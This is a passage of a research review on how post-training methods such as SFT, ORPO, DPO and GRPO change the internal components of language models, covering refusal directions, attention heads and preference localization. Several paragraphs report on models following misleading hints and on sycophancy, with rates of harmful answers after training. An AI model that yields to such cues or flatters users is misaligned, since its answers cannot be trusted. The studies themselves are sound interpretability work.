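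Only the comparison between SFT and ORPO tests the effect of the algorithm, and its results are mixed. In Qwen, the same MLP mattered most after both methods. In Gemma, many components had similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47, and their ranking changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. Only Llama showed a clear difference between the methods. Even so, the attention head with the largest effect after SFT (−0.33) had a weaker effect in the same direction after ORPO (−0.15).

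The models also differed in how well they refused, so some internal differences may simply reflect stronger refusal. On one set of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers to 34.3% after SFT, 6.7% after reasoning-augmented SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. This is a small university study with one training run for each combination of model and method, and two evaluations of the same Gemma ORPO model disagreed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

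### What the starting model already has

Reuse may depend on whether the starting model already shows the behavior. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found clearer evidence of reuse when DPO started from an SFT model that had already learned to refuse. A refusal direction taken from the SFT model kept its function after DPO in four model families, and it also survived most of the other training methods in the study.

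The results from Nguyen and colleagues loosely fit this explanation. Before they trained the models, Qwen gave harmful answers to 33.3% of the requests in the same test, compared with 65.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Gemma. Qwen therefore had the most existing refusal to build on, and it is also the model in which SFT and ORPO shared their strongest component. Three models are too few to establish the pattern.

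Pretraining can also determine which components later training uses. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on simple copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of the tasks. With a balanced pretraining curriculum, refusal depended on one input to an attention block. With an imbalanced curriculum, it also depended on another input to that block and on the MLP. In both cases, refusal depended on the components that had mattered most after pretraining.

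Gupta and colleagues, whose study of misleading hints swapped attention patterns between checkpoints, also tested for reuse. They copied the query and output weights of the important heads from the pretrained model into an SFT model, Tulu-3-8B. If SFT had built the tendency to follow hints into these weights, replacing them should have removed it. Instead, the model followed misleading hints on 81% to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before. The copied heads still received input from layers that SFT had changed, so the difference between the two models may come from those layers.

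Very little SFT was enough to bring out the tendency to follow misleading hints. After training on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no such hints, the pretrained Llama model followed them in 86% to 94% of cases. The full Tulu SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, followed them in 80%. In the lightly trained models, restoring eight attention heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 54% to 73% of the answers the hint had changed, while restoring random heads had almost no effect.

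An existing behavior can also look new if researchers test the models in different formats. In July, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that alignment tuning was largely responsible for this susceptibility to hints. The October study found that most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a hint to change. In that format, tuning seemed to increase susceptibility in four models, but the increase disappeared or reversed in three of them when the pretrained and tuned versions both read plain text. Prakhar Gupta is the first author of both studies and of the context-grounding study, so much of the evidence for reuse comes from one researcher's work.

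### Do SFT and reinforcement learning keep the same heads?

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning kept more of the original components than SFT did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with Dr. GRPO, and searched each model for a set of attention heads that could account for its answers. The set after reinforcement learning included about 68% of the heads in the starting model's set, compared with 52% after SFT.

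The sets are so large that much of this overlap could be chance. The starting model's set contained 297 heads, just over half of the total. A random set as large as the one found after reinforcement learning would include about 51% of them, and one as large as the set found after SFT would include about 46%. The overlap is thus only slightly above chance after SFT but clearly higher after reinforcement learning.

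The result is harder to explain because reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so it would have had to restore heads that SFT had dropped. Alternatively, the search may find somewhat different heads each time, and repeating it on one unchanged model would test this. The result still agrees with Park and colleagues, who found that SFT recruited many new heads for reasoning and GRPO only a few.

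A reproducible internal change may not mean that the model works differently. Chen and colleagues found that SFT consistently changes which features are active together, then ran a causal test on 4,816 prompts. Interfering with the features whose links had changed had 12 times the average effect of interfering with matched random features, so these features clearly matter. But the test of whether their role was specific to the training stage gave the opposite of the expected result at two of three settings, and the third setting failed a quality check. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that SFT changed the mechanism.

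### Locating preferences in one layer

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) examined where in a model preference training has its effect. He replaced the activations of one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B with those from its instruction-tuned version, then measured how much more likely the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one on 80 pairs of answers. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16.

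Activations at layer 8 include everything that earlier layers added, so this does not mean that training mainly changed layer 8. A regression also singled out layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the two models there predicted a smaller effect.

Chaudhury also found that four directions from the tuned model's activations reproduced the full effect at layer 9. These directions describe the activations as a whole, not their difference from the original model's, so they don't show that training made a low-dimensional change. The result contrasts with the diffuse changes that reduced toxicity after DPO, but it isn't clear which algorithm produced the tuned model, because the paper's text describes it as a product of SFT and a figure labels it DPO.
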